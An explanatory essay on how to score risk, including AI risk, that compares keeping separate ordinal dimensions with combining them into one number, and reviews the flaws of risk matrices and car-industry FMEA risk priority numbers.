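# Assessing AI risk with separate ordinal dimensions or a single score

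## What it means to score a risk

Risk assessment is the practice of working out what harm an activity or product could do, how likely that harm is, and what to do about it. Engineers have long done this for reactors and cars, and governments and developers now do it for artificial intelligence (AI). Official definitions of risk tend to combine the probability of a harm with its severity. The European Union's AI Act does this, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), a guide from an association of privacy professionals. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI guidance of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences.

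Neither definition includes a formula. "Severity" also combines several judgments, since a harm can affect many people slightly or ruin a few, and can be permanent or brief. Anyone comparing two AI systems must therefore either reduce everything to a scalar score, a single number for the whole risk, or keep a risk profile, the list of ratings on each dimension, and reason from that. The choice can change which of two hazards an organisation fixes first.

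### Five dimensions

Breadth is how many people, organisations or systems a harm reaches. A faulty AI fraud filter at a small credit union might block a few hundred cards, and the same filter at a national bank might block millions.

Depth is how badly each affected party is harmed. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026), a study of AI systems that advise patients, rates telling a patient to stop their insulin at 5, the top of its severity scale, and suggesting an over-the-counter saline rinse at 1. Depth and breadth can vary independently. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), illustrates this with leaked credentials. The leak has the same depth whether one person or a thousand receive them, and only its breadth changes.

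Reversibility is whether those affected can return to their earlier position, how quickly, and at what cost. *AURA-Eval* splits this into a technical question (can someone restore the data?) and a practical one (can anyone undo the real-world effects?). If an agent deletes a law firm's shared folder, there may be no technical damage if a backup exists, but the harm can still be permanent if a court deadline passes before anyone restores the files.

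Consequence is the outcome of a hazard and whatever follows from it, regardless of how likely it is. If an agent posts a company's passwords online, the consequence includes the break-ins, the stolen money and the weeks of repair. Breadth, depth and reversibility all describe a consequence. Likelihood is how probable the event is over a stated period or number of uses. The stated period matters because an event that is rare per use can still happen often. A medical chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose once in 100,000 answers does so ten times a day on average if it gives a million answers a day.

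The literature uses terms inconsistently, so two assessments that both report a rating for "scale" may have rated different things. *AURA-Eval* uses "scale" for breadth, while human rights texts use "scale" for depth and "scope" for breadth. In a list of dimensions that *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) takes from earlier work, "scope" means the type of entity harmed. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) groups breadth and persistence under "magnitude".

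### What the numbers stand for

Most assessors rate these dimensions with numbers, often from 1 to 5. The arithmetic they can validly do with these numbers depends on what the numbers stand for. In the standard account, *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) argued that there are several kinds of measurement and that each permits different arithmetic.

A nominal scale uses numbers only as names, like the numbers on football shirts. About all one can do with them is count the cases in each class and find the most common class. An ordinal scale also puts the classes in order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where one mineral ranks above another but the steps between ranks are not assumed to be equal. Medians and percentiles make sense on an ordinal scale, but strictly speaking averages do not. An interval scale, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit, has equal steps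 but an arbitrary zero. Differences and averages are meaningful on it, but 20 degrees is not "twice as hot" as 10. A ratio scale, such as length, weight or a count of people, has equal steps and a true zero, and it is the only one of the four on which "twice as much" is meaningful.

The same test applies to all four types of scale: a conclusion should still hold when someone swaps one legitimate set of numbers for another. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses the example of inches and centimetres. Both represent length equally well, so no sound conclusion about length should depend on the choice between them. A ratio scale allows multiplying the numbers by a constant. An interval scale also allows adding a constant. An ordinal scale allows any renumbering that keeps the order.

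Multiplied risk ratings fail this test. Take two hazards rated on five levels. Hazard A has likelihood 2 and severity 5, and hazard B has 3 and 3. The usual practice is to multiply, so A scores 10, B scores 9, and A goes to the top of the list. Now give the same five levels different numbers in the same order:

| Numbers given to the five levels | Hazard A | Hazard B | Worse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
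| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3 × 3 = 9 | A |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 2 × 2 = 4 | Tie |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 4 × 4 = 16 | B |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2 × 16 = 32 | 4 × 4 = 16 | A |

The hazards are the same in every row, but the scoring method changes which one ranks as worse. This is called a rank reversal. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes both alternative numberings, the one that starts at zero and the one that doubles at each level, in its collection of common schemes. The zero-based row differs from the first only by subtracting 1 from each level's number, which is legitimate even on an interval scale. Multiplying is therefore justified only if the scale has a true zero as well as equal steps.

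*Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), a critique of scoring in IT security, reaches the same conclusion with a simpler argument. If the levels were labelled A to E instead of 1 to 5, nobody would try to multiply B by C, yet the digits carry no more information than the letters.

If one hazard is at least as bad as another on both scales and worse on one, it scores higher under any positive numbering that keeps the order. But in mixed pairs like A and B, each hazard is worse on one scale. An assessor who is free to number the two scales separately can make either hazard score higher by widening the gap between the numbers on the scale where that hazard is worse. For these pairs, which are the ones people wanted a score to compare, the product reflects the numbering at least as much as the ratings.

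Researchers disagree about how seriously to take these limits on arithmetic with ordinal data. Stevens himself granted that averaging such data often "leads to fruitful results" and saw no point in outlawing it, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps between levels are unequal. Velleman and Wilkinson go further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that people who apply the typology ignore both its early critics and decades of progress in data analysis. Some arithmetic can also be justified by how a scale is designed. If each level stands for ten times the quantity of the level below, the sum of two level numbers tracks the product of the real quantities, because logarithms add when quantities multiply. This justifies adding scores on scales built that way, but it doesn't justify multiplying scores on a five-level scale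 from "minor" to "catastrophic" without having asked how far apart the levels are.

### Measuring and combining are separate choices

An assessor chooses whether to measure each dimension on an ordinal or a ratio scale, and separately chooses whether to combine the dimensions into a single score. All four combinations of these choices exist, though arguments about risk scores often treat "quantitative" and "single number" as the same thing.

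*Article 7* of the AI Act calls for ordinal judgments without a formula. It lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use to the Act's high-risk list, including the intensity of the harm, its ability to affect many people, how dependent those people are on the system's output, and how easily someone can reverse that output. These are matters of degree, and the article assigns them no weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an AI developer's framework that does use a formula, multiplying ordinal ratings of likelihood, severity and observability into a score from 1 to 64.

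| | Dimensions kept apart | Dimensions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal scales | The AI Act's criteria for extending its high-risk list | A developer's score from 1 to 64 |
| Ratio scales | An incident record in natural units: 2,000 accounts exposed, $40 lost per account, nine days to restore service | Expected loss: a 1% yearly chance of losing $5 million comes to $50,000 a year |

The curves that nuclear engineers draw of accident frequency against number of deaths also belong in the bottom left cell.

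Some dimensions suit ratio scales better than others. Breadth is a count and likelihood is a probability, so both have a true zero and equal units when the data exist. Days to recovery is a good measure of reversibility, except when the harm is permanent. Depth is the hardest dimension to put on a ratio scale. *AI Harmonics* (2025), a proposal for ranking AI harms, uses ordinal severity by default because the "distance" between psychological, financial and physical harm may have no meaningful measure.

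Converting a quantity to a level loses information even before the levels are multiplied. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week with a plane that leaks 100 litres every half year. On his scales the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, for a score of 6. The plane gets the top impact rating of 4, but the frequency scale has no level between "monthly" and "yearly". If its leak is rated yearly, the plane scores 4, below the car, even though it leaks 200 litres a year and the car leaks 26. If the leak is rated monthly, the plane scores 8. The impact scale also shows range compression, where very different risks receive the same rating because the scale has few levels. Every leak above ten litres gets a 4, so a 100-litre leak gets the same rating as the loss of a tanker's whole load.

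Krisper proposes estimating real quantities, with ranges and probability distributions to express the uncertainty, and then multiplying them. Others accept that the measurements will stay ordinal, so they don't multiply them. Both sides agree that multiplying ranks is unsound, but this doesn't settle whether a single score is a good idea.

### Rules for combining ratings

An aggregation rule combines several ratings into one result. Its main feature is whether it is compensatory, meaning that a good rating on one dimension can cancel a bad one on another.

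Multiplying ratings gives a compensatory score, except that a single zero makes the whole score zero. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific answers from AI models, deliberately uses that exception to give every refusal a zero, however dangerous the question. It multiplies the question's hazard level (1 to 5) by 0 if the model refuses or 1 if it does not, then by a fraction based on two ratings of the answer. These ratings, each from 1 to 4, measure how executable the answer is and how much new risk it adds, and the fraction is their sum divided by 8. Among answers, high ratings can still compensate for a lower hazard level. A level 5 question with an answer rated 2 and 2 scores 2.5, which is below the score of 3 for a level 3 question with an answer rated 4 and 4.

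A weighted sum multiplies each rating by a weight for its importance and adds the results. It is also compensatory. The UK government's *Multi-criteria analysis*, a 2009 manual for officials that newer guidance has replaced, recommends this rule for most decisions, provided that preferences on one criterion do not depend on performance on another. Harm often fails to meet that condition. For example, an increase from a hundred victims to a million matters far more if each victim loses a limb than if each loses a minute.

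The maximum takes the worst rating and ignores the others, so it is not compensatory. The study of medical advice uses it across categories of error, because its severity ratings are "ordinal, not additive", and reports the number of categories separately. Taking the maximum is safe when the ratings share a scale, since finding the largest requires only their order. Taking it across different dimensions assumes that a 5 for breadth is as bad as a 5 for depth.

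A veto is non-compensatory because it rejects any option that crosses a limit on one dimension, regardless of how the option scores on the others. *Multi-criteria analysis* accepts vetoes when the limit comes from outside, such as a safety threshold, but warns that limits chosen after seeing how the options score can introduce bias.

Priority order, also called lexicographic order, compares two risks on the most important dimension and uses the next one only to break a tie. It is not compensatory either, because even the smallest difference on the first dimension outweighs any difference on the others.

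A decision table assigns an action directly to each combination of ratings, without arithmetic. Whoever writes the table decides for each combination whether low breadth can offset high depth, so the table can be compensatory for some combinations and not others.

Dominance ranks one risk above another only if it is at least as bad on every dimension and worse on at least one. It needs no weights, and it does not let a low score on one dimension offset a high score on another. However, it leaves most pairs unranked. According to the manual, "in practice, dominance is rare".

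After choosing a compensatory rule, an assessor still has to choose a formula. *Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout and colleagues, 2025) uses three formulas for combining likelihood and severity, each on a scale of 1 to 6: their average, their product, and likelihood times severity squared. A panel of experts chooses among them. If one risk has likelihood 2 and severity 5, and another has likelihood 4 and severity 3, both average 3.5. The product ranks the second risk higher, 12 to 10, while the formula that squares severity ranks the first higher, 50 to 36.

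### A chatbot and a benefits office

Suppose a retailer's chatbot has given two million customers slightly wrong advice about refunds, and a model in a benefits office has wrongly cut off 300 people, some of whom lost their homes. Both errors have already happened, so likelihood doesn't affect which is worse.

Suppose an assessor uses five levels for each dimension. For breadth, 1 means up to a thousand people and 5 means more than a million. For depth, 2 means a small loss of money or time and 5 means losing a home, a livelihood or a life. For irreversibility, 5 means the harm is permanent. The chatbot gets 5 for breadth, 2 for depth and 1 for irreversibility, because the retailer can pay the refunds late. The benefits model gets 1 for breadth, 5 for depth and 4 for irreversibility, because back payments do not undo an eviction.

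| Rule | Chatbot | Benefits model | Worse system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of breadth and depth | 10 | 5 | Chatbot |
| Product of all three | 10 | 20 | Benefits model |
| Sum of all three, equal weights | 8 | 10 | Benefits model |
| Maximum | 5 | 5 | Tie |
| Veto on any depth of 5 | Allowed | Blocked | Benefits model |
| Priority order, breadth first | 5 | 1 | Chatbot |
| Priority order, depth first | 2 | 5 | Benefits model |
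| Dominance | – | – | No ranking |

Neither system is worse on every dimension, because the chatbot is worse on breadth and the benefits model is worse on the other two. Multiplying breadth by depth makes the chatbot the bigger problem, but including reversibility changes the ranking to put the benefits model first. The veto doesn't depend on the number of customers affected, even though there are two million of them. Many readers will feel sure that the benefits model is worse and will be tempted to choose whichever rule agrees. That is a reasonable way to test a rule, but it means that they made the judgment before doing the arithmetic.

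Ratio scales change the exercise but still require judgment. If the wrong advice costs each customer $4, the chatbot has done $8 million of damage. The two systems are then equally harmful if the average harm to each of the 300 people cut off from benefits is about $26,700. Anyone who values that harm more highly must rank the benefits model as worse, and anyone who values it less must rank the chatbot as worse. Some people find it offensive to put a price on an eviction, but doing so lets critics see and challenge an assumption that a depth rating of 5 hides.

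### Why people want one number, and why others resist

One practical reason to use a single score is that resources are limited. NIST points out that nobody can eliminate every risk and that trying to do so wastes resources, so organisations should direct effort at the highest risks first. An agency with 200 AI systems and the money to audit ten needs to decide which to audit first, but dominance will leave most of the 200 unranked.

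Officials deciding whether a safeguard is worth its price need more than a ranking, because they have to compare the size of its benefit with its cost. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), the UK civil service's current introduction to the subject, objects that methods that produce only a ranking cannot support a judgment of value for money.

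Another argument for a single score is accountability. An outsider can recompute a published formula, dispute its weights and check whether the agency applied it evenly, but can't check an official's claim to have "taken all factors into account". *Multi-criteria analysis* observes that people who look at a table of uncombined ratings tend, often without noticing, to add them up as if every column counted equally, or to reject options because of one column that caught their eye. On this view, readers of the table combine the ratings even when the agency doesn't, and nobody can inspect how they do it.

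People who resist a single score worry first that it discards information. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) observes that one incident can have different severity ratings for its immediate harm, its secondary harm and the harm a reader infers from the description, and that a single score cannot represent all three. A manager who sees only "10" cannot tell whether to issue refunds or find someone emergency housing. NIST favours prioritising risks, but it also warns that risk measures can be oversimplified or gamed, and can miss differences between the groups affected.

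A second worry is false precision, which means stating a result more exactly than its inputs or method can support. *Informing AI Policy Assessment* has AI judges rate severity from 1.0 ("not severe") to 5.0 ("extremely severe") to one decimal place, which gives 41 possible values. The decimals are justified only if repeated ratings can reliably distinguish a 3.7 from a 3.8. Multiplying ratings can also create false precision, because a score of 20 seems to mean twice the risk of a score of 10. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report, multiplies three ordinal ratings, but its appendix states that claims such as "twice the risk" have no formal validity.

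The last objection is moral. A compensatory score implies that preventing enough small inconveniences can make up for ruining someone's life, and some people reject that trade-off however many inconveniences are prevented. Even *Multi-criteria analysis*, which firmly supports numerical scores, acknowledges that such trade-offs may be unacceptable where ethical issues are central. As a partial remedy, the Government Analysis Function suggests setting an absolute minimum on each criterion, discarding anything that fails it, and scoring the rest. This rule would exclude the benefits model before scoring, while the chatbot would pass and be prioritized against other widespread but minor errors.

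## The risk matrix

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor chooses a level for each, finds the cell where the two meet, and reads off a colour, a score or an action. National risk registers, international safety standards and military risk assessments all use the format (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021, *How People Understand Risk Matrices*). People use the result to describe how serious a hazard is, rank it against others, justify a proposal, and show that a safeguard has lowered the risk (Pickering, *Risk matrices*).

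A matrix is a decision table if someone chose the colour of each cell by judgment. In many matrices, each cell instead contains the product of the two level numbers. Wolters Kluwer, an information company, notes that the sample matrix in the UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety guidance appears to work this way. Its numbers imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, but ordinal scales do not support this arithmetic on ranks.

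### Building and reading the grid

*The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel) describes the usual procedure in the oil and gas industry. The designer picks the number of levels for likelihood and severity, most often five each, and gives each level a label, a numerical range or both. The designer then colours the cells green where the risk is acceptable, yellow where staff should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red where they must act. A team lists what could go wrong, estimates the likelihood and severity of each outcome, plots the outcomes on the grid and deals with the red ones first.

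Their example is a six-by-six matrix for drilling a well. Its likelihood levels run from "rare" (1% or less) to "likely" (more than 40%), and its cost levels from "incidental" (up to $100,000) to "catastrophic" (more than $20 million). If drilling fluid escapes into the rock, the team expects three possible outcomes. A severe loss of fluid has a 40% chance and would cost $1 million to $5 million. Trouble controlling the pressure in the well has a 10% chance and would cost $5 million to $20 million. A blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil or gas) has a 5% chance and would cost more than $20 million. The matrix colors the fluid loss red and the other two outcomes yellow.

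The matrix keeps likelihood and severity separate until the cell's colour merges them into one rating. But assessors have to combine breadth, depth and reversibility into one severity level before plotting a risk. This is easy for drilling costs, which are all in dollars, but much harder for a hazard that injures two workers and also pollutes a bay. The Norwegian petroleum standard NORSOK S-012 partly avoids the problem by plotting three separate consequence scales (injury, environment, and material or production cost) against a single likelihood scale.

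### Cox's conditions

In "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?" (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox examined when the colours of a matrix can agree with the quantities they represent. He defined the size of a risk as its likelihood times its severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the argument.

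Cox's minimum requirement, weak consistency, is that every risk in a red cell must be larger than every risk in a green cell. The size of a risk is the product of its likelihood and severity, so risks of equal size lie on a curve that slopes downwards, with likelihood falling as severity rises. If a red cell shares an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge passes through both cells. Some risks in the green cell then lie above the curve and are larger than some risks in the red cell that lie below it, which violates weak consistency. Red and green cells therefore cannot share an edge, and a matrix needs at least three colours.

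Red cells cannot appear in the bottom row or the left column either. Both contain likelihoods or severities close to zero, so the line of equal risk for a small enough value passes through every cell in that row and column, including the green corner cell. A red cell there would contain risks smaller than some risks rated green.

Cox's next condition, betweenness, is that a small rise in likelihood and severity must not move a risk directly from green to red, and no two-by-two matrix can meet it.

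Ideally, equal risks would always get the same colour. This is impossible on a grid, because lines of equal risk slope across cells whose edges are horizontal and vertical. Cox therefore requires consistent colouring only for green and red, and uses the intermediate colour for cells whose risk values overlap with both.

Together, the three conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and rule out red in the column and row next to them. A three-by-three matrix with three colours can therefore be coloured in only one way. The table also shows the range of products that each cell can contain.

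| | Severity 0 to ⅓ | Severity ⅓ to ⅔ | Severity ⅔ to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ⅔ to 1 | Green: 0 to 0.33 | Yellow: 0.22 to 0.67 | Red: 0.44 to 1 |
| Likelihood ⅓ to ⅔ | Green: 0 to 0.22 | Yellow: 0.11 to 0.44 | Yellow: 0.22 to 0.67 |
| Likelihood 0 to ⅓ | Green: 0 to 0.11 | Green: 0 to 0.22 | Green: 0 to 0.33 |

A four-by-four matrix also has only one solution, with the four cells in the top right corner red.

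Even this colouring puts some pairs of risks in the wrong order. A risk with likelihood 0.95 and severity 0.65 has a product of 0.62 and is yellow, while one with 0.7 for both has a product of 0.49 and is red. Cox uses yellow only to separate green from red, as Thomas and colleagues explain, but most users take it to mean a medium-sized risk.

The bottom right cell may surprise safety managers more. It is green even though it includes a 30% chance of the worst outcome on the scale, because 0.3 times 1 is only 0.3. Few people would call such a risk acceptable. Cox's conditions apply only to people who accept probability times severity as the right measure of risk. Anyone who would veto a high chance of catastrophe has a reason to colour that cell red, but the colours would then no longer match expected loss.

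### Worse than random

Cox's most damaging result concerns negatively correlated risks, where the likely events are mild and the severe events are unlikely. Take a two-by-two matrix that splits both axes at 0.5, where a risk is green if both values are low, red if both are high, and yellow otherwise. Suppose that likelihood and severity add up to 0.8 for every risk on the list. A risk with 0.4 for both has a product of 0.16 and is green. A risk with likelihood 0.7 and severity 0.1 has a product of only 0.07, but it is yellow. Every yellow risk on this list has a smaller product than every green one, so sorting by colour gets every such pair wrong, while tossing a coin would get about half of them right.

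This is an extreme case, and a finer grid can fix it. The three-by-three matrix above correctly rates the risk with 0.4 for both higher (yellow) than the other (green). So negative correlation can make a matrix worse than random, but it doesn't always. According to Eight to Late, negative correlation is common because many projects face both frequent small problems and rare large ones.

Cox also found a reversed pair in the US military standard MIL-STD-882C. As Krisper retells it, one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The one-ounce spill counts as a "negligible" hazard, so its risk is rated medium, while the ten-pound spill counts as "marginal" or even "critical", so its risk is rated high. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large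 one. The frequency scale has no level high enough to separate hourly from weekly events, so the matrix ranks the machines only by the size of each spill.

The drilling matrix has the same weakness at the top of its cost scale. A loss of $21 million and a loss of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo blowout cost BP, are both "catastrophic" and score 6, though the second is more than 2,000 times the first. This range compression also undermines one of the uses on Pickering's list, because a safeguard that cut the possible loss from $50 billion to $21 million would leave the risk in the same cell and the matrix would show no benefit.

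### Thirty papers from the oil and gas industry

To find out how often such faults occur in practice, Thomas and colleagues searched OnePetro, a database of petroleum engineering papers, for "risk matrix" and "risk matrices". They found 527 papers and kept the 407 published in 2000 or later. Of these, 68 both recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing papers that repeated the same example left 30, on subjects such as equipment inspection, hazard analysis, and health and safety.

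| What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|
| Colours that break at least one of Cox's conditions | All 30 papers |
| Range compression | All 30 papers |
| A yellow outcome with a larger expected loss than the red ones | 8 papers |
| Scores defined wholly or partly in words | 97% |
| Numbering in which 1 is the worst level | 5 papers; the other 25 made 1 the mildest |
| Scores bunched in the middle of the scale | 83% of probability scores and 52% of consequence scores, in 6 papers with enough data |
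| Scores that understate the real differences on at least one axis | All 9 papers with enough data |

Breaking one of Cox's conditions can be a small matter, and elsewhere Thomas and colleagues write only that "most" of the 30 had illogical colours. The eight papers in which a yellow outcome carried a larger loss than the red ones are more worrying, because their users would spend money on the smaller losses first. The evidence for bunching is weak. The middle three levels of a five-level scale are 60% of the choices, so 52% is less than an even spread would produce. The 83% for probability might mean that assessors avoid the extremes, or that most of the hazards were neither very rare nor very common.

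The direction of the numbering changes the ranking. Thomas and colleagues scored the drilling example both ways. The expected losses in the table use the single costs they assumed for a later test, which were the midpoint of each range and $50 million for a blowout.

| Outcome | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe fluid loss | 40% of $3 million = $1.2 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (top priority) | 2 × 3 = 6 (second) |
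| Well control | 10% of $12.5 million = $1.25 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (second) | 4 × 2 = 8 (last) |
| Blowout | 5% of $50 million = $2.5 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (last) | 5 × 1 = 5 (top priority) |

With 6 as the worst level, the scores exactly reverse the order of the expected losses. If 1 is the worst level instead, lower scores mean higher risk, and the blowout moves from last place to first. The order of the expected losses also depends on an assumption about the cost of a blowout. If a blowout cost only $21 million, its expected loss would be $1.05 million, the smallest of the three. The matrix cannot record how far above $20 million the cost could go.

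In that later test, Thomas and colleagues changed the width of the categories on one axis at a time, under both numberings. The ranking changed with the width in three of the four cases, even though the hazards stayed the same.

Thomas and colleagues calculated the "lie factor" in the last row of the first table by comparing the growth in the real quantity with the growth in the score. Going from cost level 3 to 4 in the drilling matrix raises the score by a third, while the middle of the range rises from $625,000 to $3 million, an increase of 380%. The lie factor is 380 divided by 33.3, or about 11.4. The average lie factor on the probability axis was 5,935 in one of the nine papers. Any scale whose levels grow by multiplication will have a high lie factor if its labels are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. This may mislead readers who forget what the labels stand for.

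The 30 papers show how people who recommend matrices build them, but do not show that companies using matrices had more accidents or wasted more money than companies using something else. Thomas and colleagues knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, and they concede in a footnote that using a matrix may be better than doing nothing.

### How people read words and numbers

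Labels cause problems even before anyone combines them. Thomas and colleagues cite an experiment by Budescu and colleagues (2009) on the phrase "very likely". The study's guidelines defined the phrase as a probability above 0.9, but participants still gave it probabilities from 0.43 to 0.99. Budescu called this an "illusion of communication", in which people believe they agree because they use the same words. If people interpret "very likely" differently even when they are given a definition, they will probably differ more when a matrix has none. The oil and gas papers also defined the same label differently. One used "frequent" for anything that happens more than once a year, and another for anything more than once in ten years.

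Sutherland and colleagues tested the grid itself in two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. They took their likelihood categories from the UK National Risk Register, the government's published list of threats to the country: under 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25%, and over 25%. Each category covers probabilities about five times as high as the one below. For impact they used five words, from "limited" to "catastrophic". Participants saw one or two imaginary flood risks and answered simple questions, such as which was more likely, then 18 harder ones, such as which of two flood schemes had reduced the likelihood more.

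In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a "logarithmic" matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text. On the harder questions, people averaged 7.60 out of 18 with the standard matrix, 7.20 with the square cells, 7.75 with the logarithmic matrix and 7.21 with the text. Only those who saw the logarithmic matrix did significantly better than those who read the text, and the difference was small.

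The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Half saw levels numbered 1 to 5 and half saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times as large as the one before. They also varied whether the levels were explained in a separate legend or directly on the axes (or, for the text version, within the sentences).

| Format | Explanation | Score out of 18, labels 1 to 5 | Score out of 18, labels 1 to 625 |
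|---|---|---|---|
| Standard matrix | Legend | 7.60 | 10.32 |
| Standard matrix | Built in | 7.84 | 10.86 |
| Logarithmic matrix | Legend | 7.40 | 10.10 |
| Logarithmic matrix | Built in | 8.36 | 11.05 |
| Text | Legend | 7.23 | 10.91 |
| Text | Built in | 7.09 | 9.19 |

Changing the labels raised the average score from 7.61 to 10.39, far more than any other change. Some of the harder questions asked how many times more likely one risk was than another, and people could read the answers directly from the new labels. Sutherland and colleagues removed those questions and still found a large improvement. The shape of the cells had little effect. Putting the explanation on the axes seemed to help people who read the matrices but hurt those who read the text, perhaps because it made the sentences long and dense.

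These results support the complaint behind the lie factor. Participants who had just read that each step meant a fivefold increase still did badly when the labels went up by one. Expertise may not solve this, since Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey in which only 56% of professional ecologists correctly read graphs with two logarithmic axes, against 93% for ordinary graphs. Even with the better labels, participants got only 58% of the harder questions right. Most of them had no experience with matrices, and none had to rank a register of fifty risks or spend a budget. The experiments also did not test colours, which most people rely on to read a matrix.

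The new labels also have a drawback. The register's impact scale is ordinal, so labelling its top level 625 implies a measurement that nobody has made. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers could make a rough assessment look precise. They still consider vague words the greater danger, noting that intelligence analysts have taken "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance.

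### Repair or replace

Defenders of matrices mostly point to how they help the people who use them. Julian Talbot (2018), who writes on risk management, argues that matrices prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating, keep workshops on track, make priorities somewhat more consistent, and direct decision-makers to the most important risks. In a later article, Talbot accepts most of the critics' findings but compares their studies to laboratory tests of a drug's lethal dose, which do not reflect how people use the drug. He argues that we can learn little about real results by studying a poorly defined matrix without the inputs that people give it.

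This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it leaves the benefits unproven. A team could have the same discussion using a list of estimates. Krisper, following the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard, adds that talking about risks can give people a sense of achievement whether or not their decisions improve. Cox's analysis and the oil and gas study undermine the claim about priorities more than the other claims.

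A stronger defence of risk matrices is that they can be designed better. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, says that users can avoid reversed rankings if they know which model of risk underlies their matrix and map the levels carefully onto it. Logarithmic categories with defined limits help. Suppose that each level on both axes covers a fivefold range. A likelihood of 1% to 5% and a cost of $1 million to $5 million give an expected loss between $10,000 and $250,000. One level up on either axis, the range is $50,000 to $1.25 million, which overlaps with the first, so two risks in these cells can still be ranked in the wrong order. Two levels up in total, the range is $250,000 to $6.25 million, which does not overlap with the first. Adding the level numbers therefore ranks two risks correctly whenever their totals differ by at least two, which is a much stronger guarantee than the drilling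 scores provide.

However, this guarantee fails in the lowest and highest categories if they are open-ended. The register's lowest likelihood category, "under 0.2%", includes both a one-in-a-thousand event and a one-in-a-billion event. Rare disasters, which are often the reason for keeping a register, fall into these categories. Logarithmic levels also don't help with harms that nobody can measure on a common scale.

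Cox advised organisations to use matrices with caution and to explain the judgments built into them. He did not call for abolishing matrices, and his three conditions are instructions for designing a better one. Krisper goes further, concluding that assessors should avoid matrices altogether and use quantitative methods wherever possible. He lists 24 problems: four in choosing what to rate, eight in rating it, four in combining the ratings, six in ranking the results and two in acting on them. They include ambiguous categories, small changes that push a rating over a boundary, lost information about uncertainty, and thresholds chosen because they were round numbers.

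Krisper's list of 24 problems makes the case for replacing matrices with quantitative methods look stronger than it is, because at least six of the problems affect both. By Krisper's own account, these include the four problems in choosing what to rate, although statistics can help with three of them. Quantitative methods also need an arbitrary threshold for tolerable risk, and feedback on them is just as slow, because a predicted accident may take years to happen and the people who predicted it may have left by then. Krisper is right that there is hardly any evidence that matrices work, but he reports no trial in which teams using quantitative methods made better decisions than teams using matrices, and he was still collecting evidence that his own quantitative tool was correct.

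His argument is strongest against the best matrices, which define their categories with numerical ranges. A team that can place a hazard at a 1% to 5% probability and a loss of $1 million to $5 million has already made the estimates that a quantitative method needs, and could multiply the ranges directly instead of converting them to a colour. If a team can't make those estimates, it can still choose a cell from verbal labels, but its members may understand the labels differently. The matrix is then defensible as a rough sort, to pick out the hazards that everyone rates high on both axes and set aside those that everyone rates low, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two yellow risks gets the money.

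## Multiplied ratings in car making and in NVIDIA's AI framework

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the car industry's standard way of looking for faults before they happen. A team of engineers goes through a design or production process step by step and records how each part could fail, what would cause the failure and what would result. For example, a headlight switch might stick in the "on" position in cold weather and drain the battery. The method dates from a 1949 US military standard, and Ford brought it into car making in the 1970s (Barsalou, *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, 2022). Hospitals and makers of medical products also use it.

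### The risk priority number

FMEA combines three ratings, each from 1 to 10, whereas a risk matrix combines two. Severity is how bad the effect is, from something nobody notices (1) to a danger to life (10). Occurrence is how often the cause arises. Detection is how likely the factory's checks are to miss the problem, so a 10 means they will almost certainly miss it. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, which runs from 1 to 1,000.

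An FMEA can have hundreds of lines, so the team starts with the highest numbers and works down until it runs out of time or money. Some customers also set a threshold, such as 100, above which the supplier must act. Barsalou and several of the specialists he cites advise against thresholds, but another of them recommends 100.

Quality Digest, a trade publication for quality engineers, showed in 2020 what can go wrong. It compared two failures that both score 240:

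| | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous fault, usually caught | 10 | 8 | 3 | 240 |
| Minor annoyance, rarely caught | 3 | 8 | 10 | 240 |

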